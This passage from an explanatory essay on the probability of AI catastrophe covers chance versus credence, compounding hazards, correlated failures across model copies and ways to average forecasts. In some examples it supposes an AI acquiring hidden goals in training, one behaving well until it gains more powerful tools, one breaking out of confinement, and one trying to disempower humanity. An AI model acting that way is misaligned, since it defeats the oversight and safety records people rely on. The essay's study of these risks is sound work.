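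The method still needs initial probabilities for the pushes. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow takes them from the credences a reasonable person could begin with. In *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, Myrvold (2010) uses the method to define a kind of chance that can exist under deterministic laws. Two observers may disagree a good deal about how hard the croupier will push and still reach almost the same credence in black.

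These probabilities don't fit neatly into either category. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, describe a similar puzzle about heat. Someone who knew the exact position and momentum of every particle in a gas would seem to have no use for probabilities, which suggests that they reflect ignorance. Yet the theory that uses them accurately describes everything from steam engines to stars, whoever is observing. In the talk *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold (2021) questions whether the usual two kinds of probability are enough for physics. For practical purposes, the wheel's 50% can count as a chance, because it barely depends on what anyone believes about the push.

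### Whether AI development resembles the wheel

Some parts of AI development do resemble the wheel. Training a model usually starts from random numbers, and the developer can repeat it with different ones. Suppose a developer trains a small model 1,000 times, and about 30 of the resulting models acquire a hidden goal, whichever way the computer generates the random numbers. A 3% chance per training run would then be as objective as the wheel's, even though the computer is deterministic. If all 1,000 models acquired the goal, or none did, the case would be more like that of the bomb and the atmosphere.

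The future of AI as a whole looks more like the wheel with two bands. A wide range of histories probably end well if alignment is easy and badly if it is hard enough. Small accidents would make little difference to which of Harriet's three models is true. If a friend gave the doom model 50% instead of Harriet's 5%, no process like the spinning of the wheel would bring their answers together.

Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ widely, but that doesn't show that it has no objective chance. People who disagreed about how many pockets on a roulette wheel were black would also give different probabilities of landing on black, and the wheel would still have a chance of doing so. Perhaps AI forecasters similarly disagree about how AI development works rather than about its starting conditions. But nobody can yet describe how AI development works as physicists can describe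 how a wheel slows, and until someone can, there is little reason to think that a stable chance underlies the estimates.

### Outcomes that people can change

In his 1946 article, Bethe wrote that an "immeasurably greater danger" than igniting the atmosphere was that countries would not settle their differences before a nuclear war broke out. Governments could start or prevent a war, but no decision of theirs could have made the air burn. Whether an AI catastrophe happens also depends heavily on what companies and governments do.

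An outcome can have a stable chance even when it depends on human choices. Insurers can predict roughly how many drivers will have accidents, though each driver chooses how fast to go, because the choices of many thousands of people average out. The decisions of a few governments and company heads about AI may not average out in the same way.

A forecast can also change the choices it depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without new safety rules and 4% with them. The government pays attention to a well-known forecaster, and the probability that it introduces the rules is five times whatever risk the forecaster publishes, up to 100%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the government is certain to act and the risk drops to 4%. If the forecaster publishes 4%, the government has only a 20% probability of acting, and the risk is

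0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.8%

Only a figure of about 11% remains accurate after publication. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the 20% and the 4% separately and saying which policy each assumes.

The chance of catastrophe under a policy differs from a forecaster's credence in catastrophe after learning that a government has adopted the policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks the danger from AI is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that safety rules would halve the chance of catastrophe in either case. The government has its own sources of information and is more likely to adopt the rules if the danger is severe.

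| Danger | Chance of catastrophe without rules | Chance with rules | Probability that the government introduces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Mild | 4% | 2% | 10% |

To compare the policies, the forecaster should average each column of chances, which gives 22% without rules and 11% with them. Now suppose the forecaster hears that the government has introduced the rules. This is evidence that the danger is severe, so the credence in severe danger rises to 90% and the credence in catastrophe becomes

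0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

If the forecaster heard that the government had decided against rules, their credence would be 7.6%. The rules halve the risk, but someone who compared 18.2% with 7.6% might think that they more than double it.

Before hearing any news, the forecaster has an unconditional credence of 12.9% in catastrophe. This figure already includes a guess about what the government will do, so it is the right one for an outsider deciding, say, how much to save for retirement. It doesn't help the government, which needs to know how acting would change the risk. The 11% figure for catastrophe with rules is also a credence, since the chance with rules is either 20% or 2%.

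Philosophers disagree about how to explain such conditional chances. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* argues that no earlier theory explains all their features, including their objectivity and their authority over what people should believe and choose. A forecaster also has to describe the policy precisely. "If governments regulate AI" covers anything from a reporting requirement to a worldwide ban, which could lead to very different risks. A three-year halt to training above a stated size is much clearer, though the result would still depend on whether companies obeyed.

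### Which questions about AI have a chance

The clearest AI example of a chance is the failure rate of a fixed system in a fixed kind of use. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. If the model, its settings and the mix of users stay the same, each use has some chance of producing a harmful answer, and anyone can estimate that chance by counting how often harmful answers occur. The chance changes if the developer updates the model, or if attackers discover a kind of request that produces harmful answers.

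The chance that a training method produces a model with hidden goals is similar if the result varies with the random starting numbers, but that chance exists only until training ends.

An AI catastrophe by 2050 may have an objective chance in the sense that quantum physics allows, but nobody can calculate it, and the choices of a few powerful people could change it at any time. For practical purposes, a P(doom) is a credence, even when the forecaster calls it a chance.

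Whether an alignment method can work in principle is like the question Teller asked in 1942. Take the question of whether any amount of training on human feedback could make an AI system reliably honest if it is far more intelligent than people. If the method and the standard of honesty are defined precisely enough, the answer is already yes or no, although nobody knows which. A researcher who puts the probability at 30% is expressing uncertainty about that answer, not predicting how often the method would succeed over repeated attempts, which would all fail if it can't work.

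## How risk adds up over time and across copies

Suppose an AI system has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe in one month of use, and its owner plans to run it for five years. A researcher who writes on LessWrong used to claim that the risk over the whole period would be about 95%, since the system would have to get through 60 months without a catastrophe:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954

In January 2019 the researcher posted a correction. The calculation treats the 5% as a hazard rate, which is the chance of failure per unit of time or use, given no failure so far, and assumes that this rate is known and the same every month. But the researcher's 5% came partly from not knowing how AI systems work. For example, suppose a system is either harmless or certain to cause a catastrophe on its first day, and its owner has a credence of 5% that it will cause one. The risk is then 5% over one month and still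 5% over five years, because a system that causes no catastrophe on the first day is harmless.

### From one month to sixty

Most owners would be somewhere between these two cases. They might think the system has a fixed monthly hazard, h, without knowing what it is. Suppose an owner's credence over values of h follows a Beta(1,19) distribution, which has density 19(1 − h)¹⁸. The mean of h is then 5%, but the owner has a credence of 17% that h is below 1% and 14% that it is above 10%. Someone who started with a uniform prior and then saw 18 safe months would have these beliefs.

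A system with hazard h gets through n months with chance (1 − h)ⁿ. After n safe months, the owner should therefore multiply the curve by (1 − h)ⁿ and rescale it, as with the coin of unknown bias. The new curve is (19 + n)(1 − h)¹⁸⁺ⁿ, and the average of h under it is 1/(20 + n). So the risk is 1/20 in the first month, 1/21 in the second if the first was safe, 1/22 in the third if the first two were safe, and so on. The credence that all 60 months are safe is

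19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 78/79 = 19/79

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is 24%, so the risk over five years is 60/79, or 76%. If the 60 months do pass safely, the risk in the next month is only 1/80.

| What the owner believes | First month | First 12 months | First 60 months | Month 61, if the first 60 were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is 5% a month | 5% | 46% | 95% | 5% |
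| The hazard is unknown and averages 5% | 5% | 39% | 76% | 1.25% |
| The system is lethal at once or harmless | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

All three owners would give the same figure for the first month, so nobody could work out the five-year risk from that figure alone.

### Why doubt about the hazard improves the odds

The second owner's credence in surviving five years is 24%, but an owner who simply used the average hazard of 5% would get less than 5%. The reason is easier to see with only two possible hazards. Suppose the monthly hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The credence in 60 safe months is

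0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9⁶⁰ = 0.501

or about 50%. Dangerous systems tend to fail early, so a system that has lasted a year is probably one of the harmless ones (the credence in that has risen from 50% to 78%). Someone who keeps using 5% ignores what each safe month reveals.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. As a commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* explains, the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods, because cases with high rates soon contribute little to it. Economists have questioned Weitzman's reasons for averaging as he did, but the ordinary rules of probability are enough to justify a forecaster's averaging of survival chances.

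People often make this mistake when forecasting nuclear war. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who take experts' credence of about 1% in nuclear war within a year and conclude that war within a century is more likely than not. The post uses a deliberately high figure of 5% a year to illustrate the problem. If the hazard were known to be 5% every year, the probability of avoiding war for 100 years would be 0.6%. In a model that starts at 5% and revises the figure after each peaceful year, it is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the probability of war within a century is 76% by the first method and 57% by the second. The second method is right for someone who doesn't know the hazard.

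Uncertainty has an even larger effect when forecasters know almost nothing. A comment on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* considers an unknown risk of human extinction that is the same every century, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The risk in the first century is 50%. If the risk were known to be 50% per century, humanity would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten centuries, but averaging over the prior gives 1/11, or about 9%. The average number of centuries that humanity survives is infinite, because humanity lasts so long in the unlikely cases where the risk is very small.

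Survival for any fixed period can therefore be quite likely even though failure is certain in the end. In the table's second row, the risk reaches 98% after 1,000 months. This happens because the owner gives no credence to a hazard of exactly zero. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, allow for that possibility in aircraft software:

P(no failure in n flights) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − q)ⁿ

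Here q is the chance that faulty software fails on a given flight. If engineers are 99% confident that the software has no dangerous fault, their credence in survival never drops below 99%, no matter how many flights there are.

Sandberg (2017) points out in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that a hazard has a similar effect if it falls quickly enough. If the hazard is 5% in the first month and halves every month, the total risk never reaches 10%.

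### A falling hazard can be an illusion

A group's hazard can fall even if none of its members becomes safer. This has caused confusion about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The research organisation METR measures how an agent's success rate drops as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time a human would need to do it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks about a third as long.

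Ord withdrew this proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a model to METR's data in which the hazard could rise or fall, and found that it fell for every AI model. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

The average hazard can fall over time even if the hazard of each task doesn't, according to Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 40% an hour and the other half have a hazard of 5%. The average hazard in the first hour is 22.5%. By the fifth hour, most of the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to 9.8%, though no task's hazard has changed. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are compatible with constant hazards that differ between tasks, and even with hazards that rise during each task.

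Zhao then used data from agents that had attempted the same task several times. In one METR dataset, the results for five leading models count against a hazard that is constant or falling on average, if several untestable assumptions hold. In another dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also just be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task at several lengths.

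### Independence makes risks compound

The LessWrong researcher first explained the 95% mistake as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty, saying that aleatory risk compounds and epistemic risk doesn't. Commenters replied that compounding depends instead on whether the months are independent, meaning that a safe month is no evidence about the next one.

A risk that comes from chance grows over time only if the random process runs more than once. Suppose a random process sets an AI system's values when someone first switches it on, with a 5% chance that they are hostile. This 5% is a real chance, but it doesn't grow over time because the process runs only once.

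Ignorance, on the other hand, sometimes does compound. One commenter imagined an AI system with good aims that nevertheless gives harmful answers to 1% of possible questions. Suppose the system always answers a given question in the same way, and its owner has already written down 100 questions. The outcome is settled, so nothing is left to chance. But if the owner can't tell which questions are the bad ones, and a safe answer to one is no evidence about the others, the credence in at least one harmful answer is

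1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If the owner instead had a 1% credence that the system answered every question harmfully, the figure for 100 questions would still be 1%.

Independence between decisions is easy to assume without good reason. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study self-driving-car software that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. They warn that successive decisions may affect one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation. A thousand correct decisions on one quiet road may be much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand on different roads.

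Another commenter suggested replacing monthly rates with an estimate of the probability that a system ever becomes dangerous. The researcher preferred to keep the rates, because people might run a risky system only briefly, and if the danger came later they would have time to prepare. The researcher also still took seriously the possibility that the hazard is roughly constant, for example if a system might break out of its confinement at any moment. The correction therefore shows only that the 95% doesn't follow from a credence of 5%, and the figure could still be right for some AI systems.

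### What a safe record can show

Engineers face the same problem when they approve a system before anyone has used it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as an example of how wrong such an assessment can be. In a talk the following year, Strigini (2025) showed how even modest doubt about an assessment can dominate the risk. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the chance of an accident is one in ten million per mission, but think it could otherwise be one in a hundred. Their overall credence in an accident on the first mission is

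0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand. After 500 safe missions, their credence in the higher figure should have fallen from 10% to 0.07%, and the risk on the next mission to about seven in a million. A safe record is very informative here because a system with a 1% accident rate would probably have failed by then.

A safe record is much less informative if a dangerous system would behave well until it could do serious harm. Suppose an owner has a credence of 90% that an AI system is harmless, 5% that it would cause a catastrophe within a month, and 5% that it would wait until its sixty-first month, when it is due to get access to more powerful tools. Sixty safe months rule out the second possibility but don't count against the third, so the credence in the third rises slightly, to 5/95, or 5.3%. The owner's estimate of the risk in the next month is therefore higher than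 it was for the first month. A long safe record can still be reassuring about ordinary faults, which can appear at any time.

Evidence also counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves to a new setting. The assessors begin with 80% confidence that the car is safe enough there. After 200 trouble-free driving scenarios in the new setting, a deliberately cautious calculation raises this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 trouble-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and more evidence from the old setting would barely increase it further. This limit depends largely on what the assessors believed beforehand.

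Replacing the AI system can make the risk compound again. Suppose a company releases ten models over five years, each either harmless or lethal at once, and our credence that any given model is lethal is 5%. If the models' flaws are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten would share any lethal flaw because the company trains them in the same way, the total risk is 5%, and the first safe model shows that the rest are safe too. The true risk is probably between these figures, because later models are likely to inherit some flaws, but their greater abilities could make a previously harmless flaw dangerous.

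Researchers who study existential risk distinguish state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from transition risks, which come from passing through a particular change. Nuclear war is a state risk while countries keep nuclear weapons. The move to AI far more capable than people may be mainly a transition risk. Ord has estimated a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century, mostly from AI. A commenter on the nuclear war post observes that it would be wrong to apply this figure to each later century, since humanity would not have to go through the same transition again. Sandberg concludes that people should reduce state risks as early as possible and may want to put off some transitions indefinitely.

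### Many copies of one model

Companies can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, and the calculations for months also apply to copies. If each of 60 copies has an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe this month, the risk that at least one of them does is 95%. If the copies share an unknown hazard that follows the Beta(1,19) curve, that risk is 76%. If the only danger is a flaw that makes every copy lethal, the risk is 5%.

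Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they share any flaw in those weights. Repeated runs of a model on the same task resemble copies working side by side, and in METR's data their results are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

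Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one copy will fail, but more likely that many will fail together. Now suppose that people can recover from a single failure, such as a copy deleting its user's files, and that a catastrophe happens only if at least 20 of the 60 copies fail in the same month.

| How failures are related | At least one copy fails | At least 20 copies fail |
|---|---|---|
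| Independent, with a known hazard of 5% | 95% | Less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Independent once the hazard is known, but the hazard is unknown | 76% | 0.16% |
| All copies fail or none do | 5% | 5% |

On average, three copies fail in every row. The first row has the highest chance of at least one failure and the last has the highest chance of mass failure, so which row is worst depends on which outcome one most wants to avoid. In the last case, adding copies of the same model as backups or as checks on each other does little, for the same reason that machine B's backup was useless.

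Copies can share a flaw without failing together, since they deal with different users. Suppose a forecaster has 5% credence that a model has a certain flaw, and a flawed copy has a 10% chance each month of meeting a request that triggers it. The risk from one copy over one month is 0.5%. With 60 copies, the risk that at least one fails that month is almost 5%. Adding copies can't raise the risk above 5%, because it makes users more likely to trigger an existing flaw but doesn't make the flaw more likely to exist.

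A developer can use this to decide how quickly to expand. Rushby and colleagues describe how airlines might build confidence in a new type of aircraft. A thousand test flights are far too few to support a prediction about the hundreds of millions that the type may eventually make. But they may be enough to justify flying a few aircraft for six months, which can then justify a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for introducing new systems in stages, and Strigini (2023) presents it as a way to limit risk across a whole fleet.

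Suppose the developer first runs one copy of the possibly flawed model for two years. If it never fails, the credence in the flaw drops from 5% to 0.4%, and so does the risk of launching 60 copies for a month afterward. If it does fail, the developer can fix the flaw before the launch. But this works only if people can recover from one copy's failure. If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, the two-year trial would carry a 4.6% risk, so starting with one copy would delay most of the danger without removing it.

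## How to average over rival models of AI risk

A developer who calculates the risk of running 60 copies of an AI model may have misunderstood how copies fail or made an arithmetic error. If the calculated risk is tiny, the possibility of such a mistake can matter more than the figure.

### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe *given* that the argument in the report is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, a reader's credence in the catastrophe should be

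P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is the formula for overall credence again, with a sound argument and a flawed argument as the two models. Suppose the reader has a credence of 0.1% that the argument is flawed, and thinks the catastrophe would have a probability of 0.1% if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader's credence is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

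A credence of 0.1% in a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory behind it may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The theory may be sound, but the model built on it may be too narrow. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists overlooked what one form of lithium would do, and a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. Or the calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

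P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate. The failure of an argument for safety doesn't show that the risk is high. If the reader put this risk at one in a million instead of 0.1%, the overall credence would be only two in a billion. The thousandfold increase therefore depends on a figure that Ord and colleagues chose for illustration.

Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. If an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 99%, doubt about it lowers the estimate. Someone who has 80% credence in that argument, and would put the risk at 10% without it, has an overall credence of 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 81%. A calculated risk near 10% barely changes if the probability of a flaw is only 0.1%.

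### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Physicists had used exploding stars to calculate an upper limit of two in a billion per year on the risk from the Brookhaven collider, but their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated limit.

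The safety case for the Brookhaven collider had a gap. Physicists had argued that artificial collisions should be safe because natural ones have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. They corrected for this and calculated an upper limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year. This limit was lower than the earlier one, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

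Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk that people might accept from the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula has to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good reason to be confident that it was that low, and concluded that the collider's safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

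*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the arguments about black holes changed repeatedly. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the new collider might. A 2003 report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. Johnson notes that none of this makes the collider dangerous. These changes do suggest that a failure rate of one in 10,000 for such arguments would have been optimistic.

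A 2008 safety paper addressed the problem with several arguments, including one based on the long lives of certain stars. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall credence in the earlier example would then drop from one in a million to about two in a billion. Two arguments that depend on the same theory offer much less protection, since one mistake could undermine both.

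### Multiplying six uncertain steps

Carlsmith multiplied six credences to get his estimate of about 5%. In 2022 Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, examined what happens when people are unsure of every number in such a product. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Bates assumed people would build advanced AI and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately causes with AI.

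A computer then assembled 5,000 imaginary forecasts. For each one, it picked an answer to each of the six questions at random from the respondents' answers and multiplied the six together. A single forecast could therefore combine the views of six people. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, but Bates gave a headline figure of 1.6%, their geometric mean of odds. To calculate this, one converts each of the n probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the essay later won a $25,000 prize from Open Philanthropy,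 and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Many forecasts came out low because they multiply probabilities, and one low probability makes the whole product low. A high probability elsewhere can't offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the product.

A simplified version has six independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. That makes 64 equally likely combinations.

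| Steps at 30% | Combinations | Risk | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 18% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 15 | 5.9% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.22% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01 |

The risk is 2% or less in 42 of the 64 combinations. But the mean is 4.7%, and more than half of it comes from the seven combinations in the top two rows. Using the average of 60% for every step also gives 4.7%, since 0.6⁶ = 0.047. So uncertainty about independent steps makes low-risk worlds common without lowering the overall credence.

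The same is true of the survey data. Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to each question and got 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the simulated forecasts. The essay contrasts the 1.6% with an estimate of 18.7% that ignores uncertainty, but that estimate uses the geometric mean of odds for each question. Much of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from which average Bates used and at what point in the calculation.

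The large number of low-risk worlds also depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires six things to happen. Some people think instead that safety has many requirements. If all six steps in the table were necessary to *avoid* a catastrophe, the risk would be at least 98% in 42 of the 64 combinations. Forecasters also cannot be sure that they have thought of every possibility. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, calls this state-space uncertainty and argues that it affects any estimate of P(doom).

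### Mixing different people's answers

The simulation treats the steps as independent, as if a person's estimate for one step were unrelated to their estimates for the others. A commenter on the essay questioned this with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. The average of their two forecasts is 47%. But if a computer picks one of their answers at random for each step, as in the simulation, the average drops to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Most of the resulting forecasts use Aida's 10% for some steps and Bjorn's 99% for others, a combination that neither of them believes.

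Real respondents were less consistent than Aida and Bjorn, but mixing their answers still made a considerable difference.

| Treatment of the 2022 answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates thought this difference was too large to ignore but did not invalidate the method. Jaime Sevilla, who has written about how to combine forecasts, was more critical. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, he called the assumption of independence the core problem. He recommended calculating each respondent's total first and then combining the totals with the geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3% in the table. He also doubted that such a survey was strong evidence.

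### Betting on a mixture of worlds

Another commenter challenged the geometric mean with a game. One coin is fair. A second coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a credence of 50% in each. The arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of odds is

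√(1/99 × 49/51) = 0.0985

which converts to a probability of about 9%.

Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the game is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. With a 9% chance, it would seem to lose about $11 per game. Someone who played 1,000 times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, would win about 250 games and end up roughly $5,000 ahead, so the arithmetic mean gives the right answer.

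The same average is right for a single game. Suppose a player who uses 9% sells a bookmaker a ticket for $9 that pays $100 on a win. The player then buys two tickets from the bookmaker that also pay $100 on a win. One costs $1 and is valid only if the second coin favours tails, and the other costs $49 and is valid only if it favours heads. The bookmaker refunds whichever ticket turns out to be invalid, and the valid one covers anything the player owes on the first ticket. The player therefore gains $8 if the coin favours tails and loses $40 if it favours heads. If the player also makes an even bet of $24 that the coin favours heads, which the player considers fair, both results become a loss of $16. This is a Dutch book, and the loss is the difference between $25 and $9.

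Bates had borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens when so many places seem habitable. In that setting, the average can mislead. Scott Alexander illustrates this with a god who tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average number is five billion, but the probability that there are none is 50%. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the announcement, pointed out that this explanation works because the number of civilisations differs from the probability that there are any. With AI, the quantities being averaged are already probabilities of the event in question.

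### Combining people's forecasts

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when combining several people's opinions. In tests on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters answered, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Some more complex methods did even better.

The geometric mean of odds also responds sensibly to new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give 1% and 49%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should double their odds, which doubles the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises only from 25% to 34%, which raises the odds by about half.

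A single person who is split between a world with a 1% risk and one with a 49% risk does not have this problem. If the evidence bears on the event in the same way in both worlds, it also makes the 49% world more credible, because the event is more likely there. That world's weight rises from 50% to about 60%, and the weighted arithmetic mean becomes 40%, which exactly doubles the original odds. An analyst who combines two people's forecasts with fixed weights leaves out this adjustment.

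Either average can give one person too much influence. Sanders objected that a single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever everyone else said. Bates had avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. Sevilla replied that anyone who gives 0% is not taking the question seriously, and that the arithmetic mean gives too much weight to high answers. If nine forecasters give 0.1% and one gives 90%, the arithmetic mean is 9.1%, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.25%.

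Sevilla recommends the geometric mean for combining experts' considered opinions and the arithmetic mean for models that exclude one another. On this rule, the right average for the simulation depends on what the 5,000 results represent. If they are worlds we might live in, the overall credence is 9.65%, as Zach Stein-Perlman also argued in the comments. An overall credence of 1.6% is then impossible, because 7.6% of the results had a risk above 35%, which alone contributes at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7%. If the results are opinions, 1.6% may be a reasonable summary of them. But then the fact that half of them are below 3% describes what people think and is not a 50% credence that the risk is low.

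Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The essay's main practical recommendation, that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, doesn't depend on either average.

### When the spread matters

A commenter on the essay used urns to show why a distribution of risks can be hard to interpret. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, and the overall probability of a dangerous ball is 10%. That could describe, for example, two urns with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, two urns with risks of 1% and 19%, or ten urns, of which one has a risk of 99.1% and the other nine have a risk of 0.1% each.

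Suppose that, as with the machines, a dangerous ball would cost the operator $500 million and protection costs $30 million. The operator should then buy protection whenever the risk is above 6%. How much would it be worth to learn beforehand which urn the ball will come from?

With risks of 1% and 19%, the operator would buy protection half the time and otherwise accept an expected loss of 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million. The average cost is

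0.5 × $30 million + 0.5 × $5 million = $17.5 million

which is $12.5 million less than buying protection every time. This saving is the value of the information, and the most the operator should pay for it. With risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, the information is worth nothing, because the operator would buy protection in either case.

| Risks in the urns | Value of learning which urn | Overall risk after halving the chance of the most dangerous urn |
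|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | $0 | 9.95% |
| 1% or 19% | $12.5 million | 5.5% |
| 99.1% in one urn, 0.1% in nine | $26.6 million | 5.05% |

Research is rarely so conclusive. If an inspection of the second pair of urns gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the risk would be 15.4% after a bad result and 4.6% after a good one. The operator would still skip the protection after a good result, but would save only $3.5 million on average.

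The table's last column is about changing the risk rather than learning about it. The third case offers the largest reduction to someone who can influence which urn is chosen. After that choice, the result is almost settled and intervening can do little.

If nobody can identify the urn in advance or influence which one is chosen, the three cases are equivalent for this decision. The urns may not even be real, since anyone can describe any 10% risk as a 10% credence in worlds where the disaster happens and a 90% credence in worlds where it doesn't. That spread is as wide as possible, but it is useful to an operator only if someone can tell the two kinds of world apart by inspecting them beforehand.

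The same doubt applies to the survey. Suppose a quarter of experts think safe AI is no harder to build than dangerous AI, and the rest think it is far harder. They may disagree about a technical fact, which research could uncover but policy could not change. Or they may have different expectations about who will build advanced AI. A few wealthy companies with large safety teams might build it safely where thousands of small developers would not, and governments can influence who builds it. Both kinds of disagreement would produce the same distribution of answers.

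Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave about a 75% probability that people could not, and the others gave about 50%. Research on this question would be valuable if it could move an estimate across a threshold that changes what someone does, such as the operator's 6%.

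### The humble cosmologist

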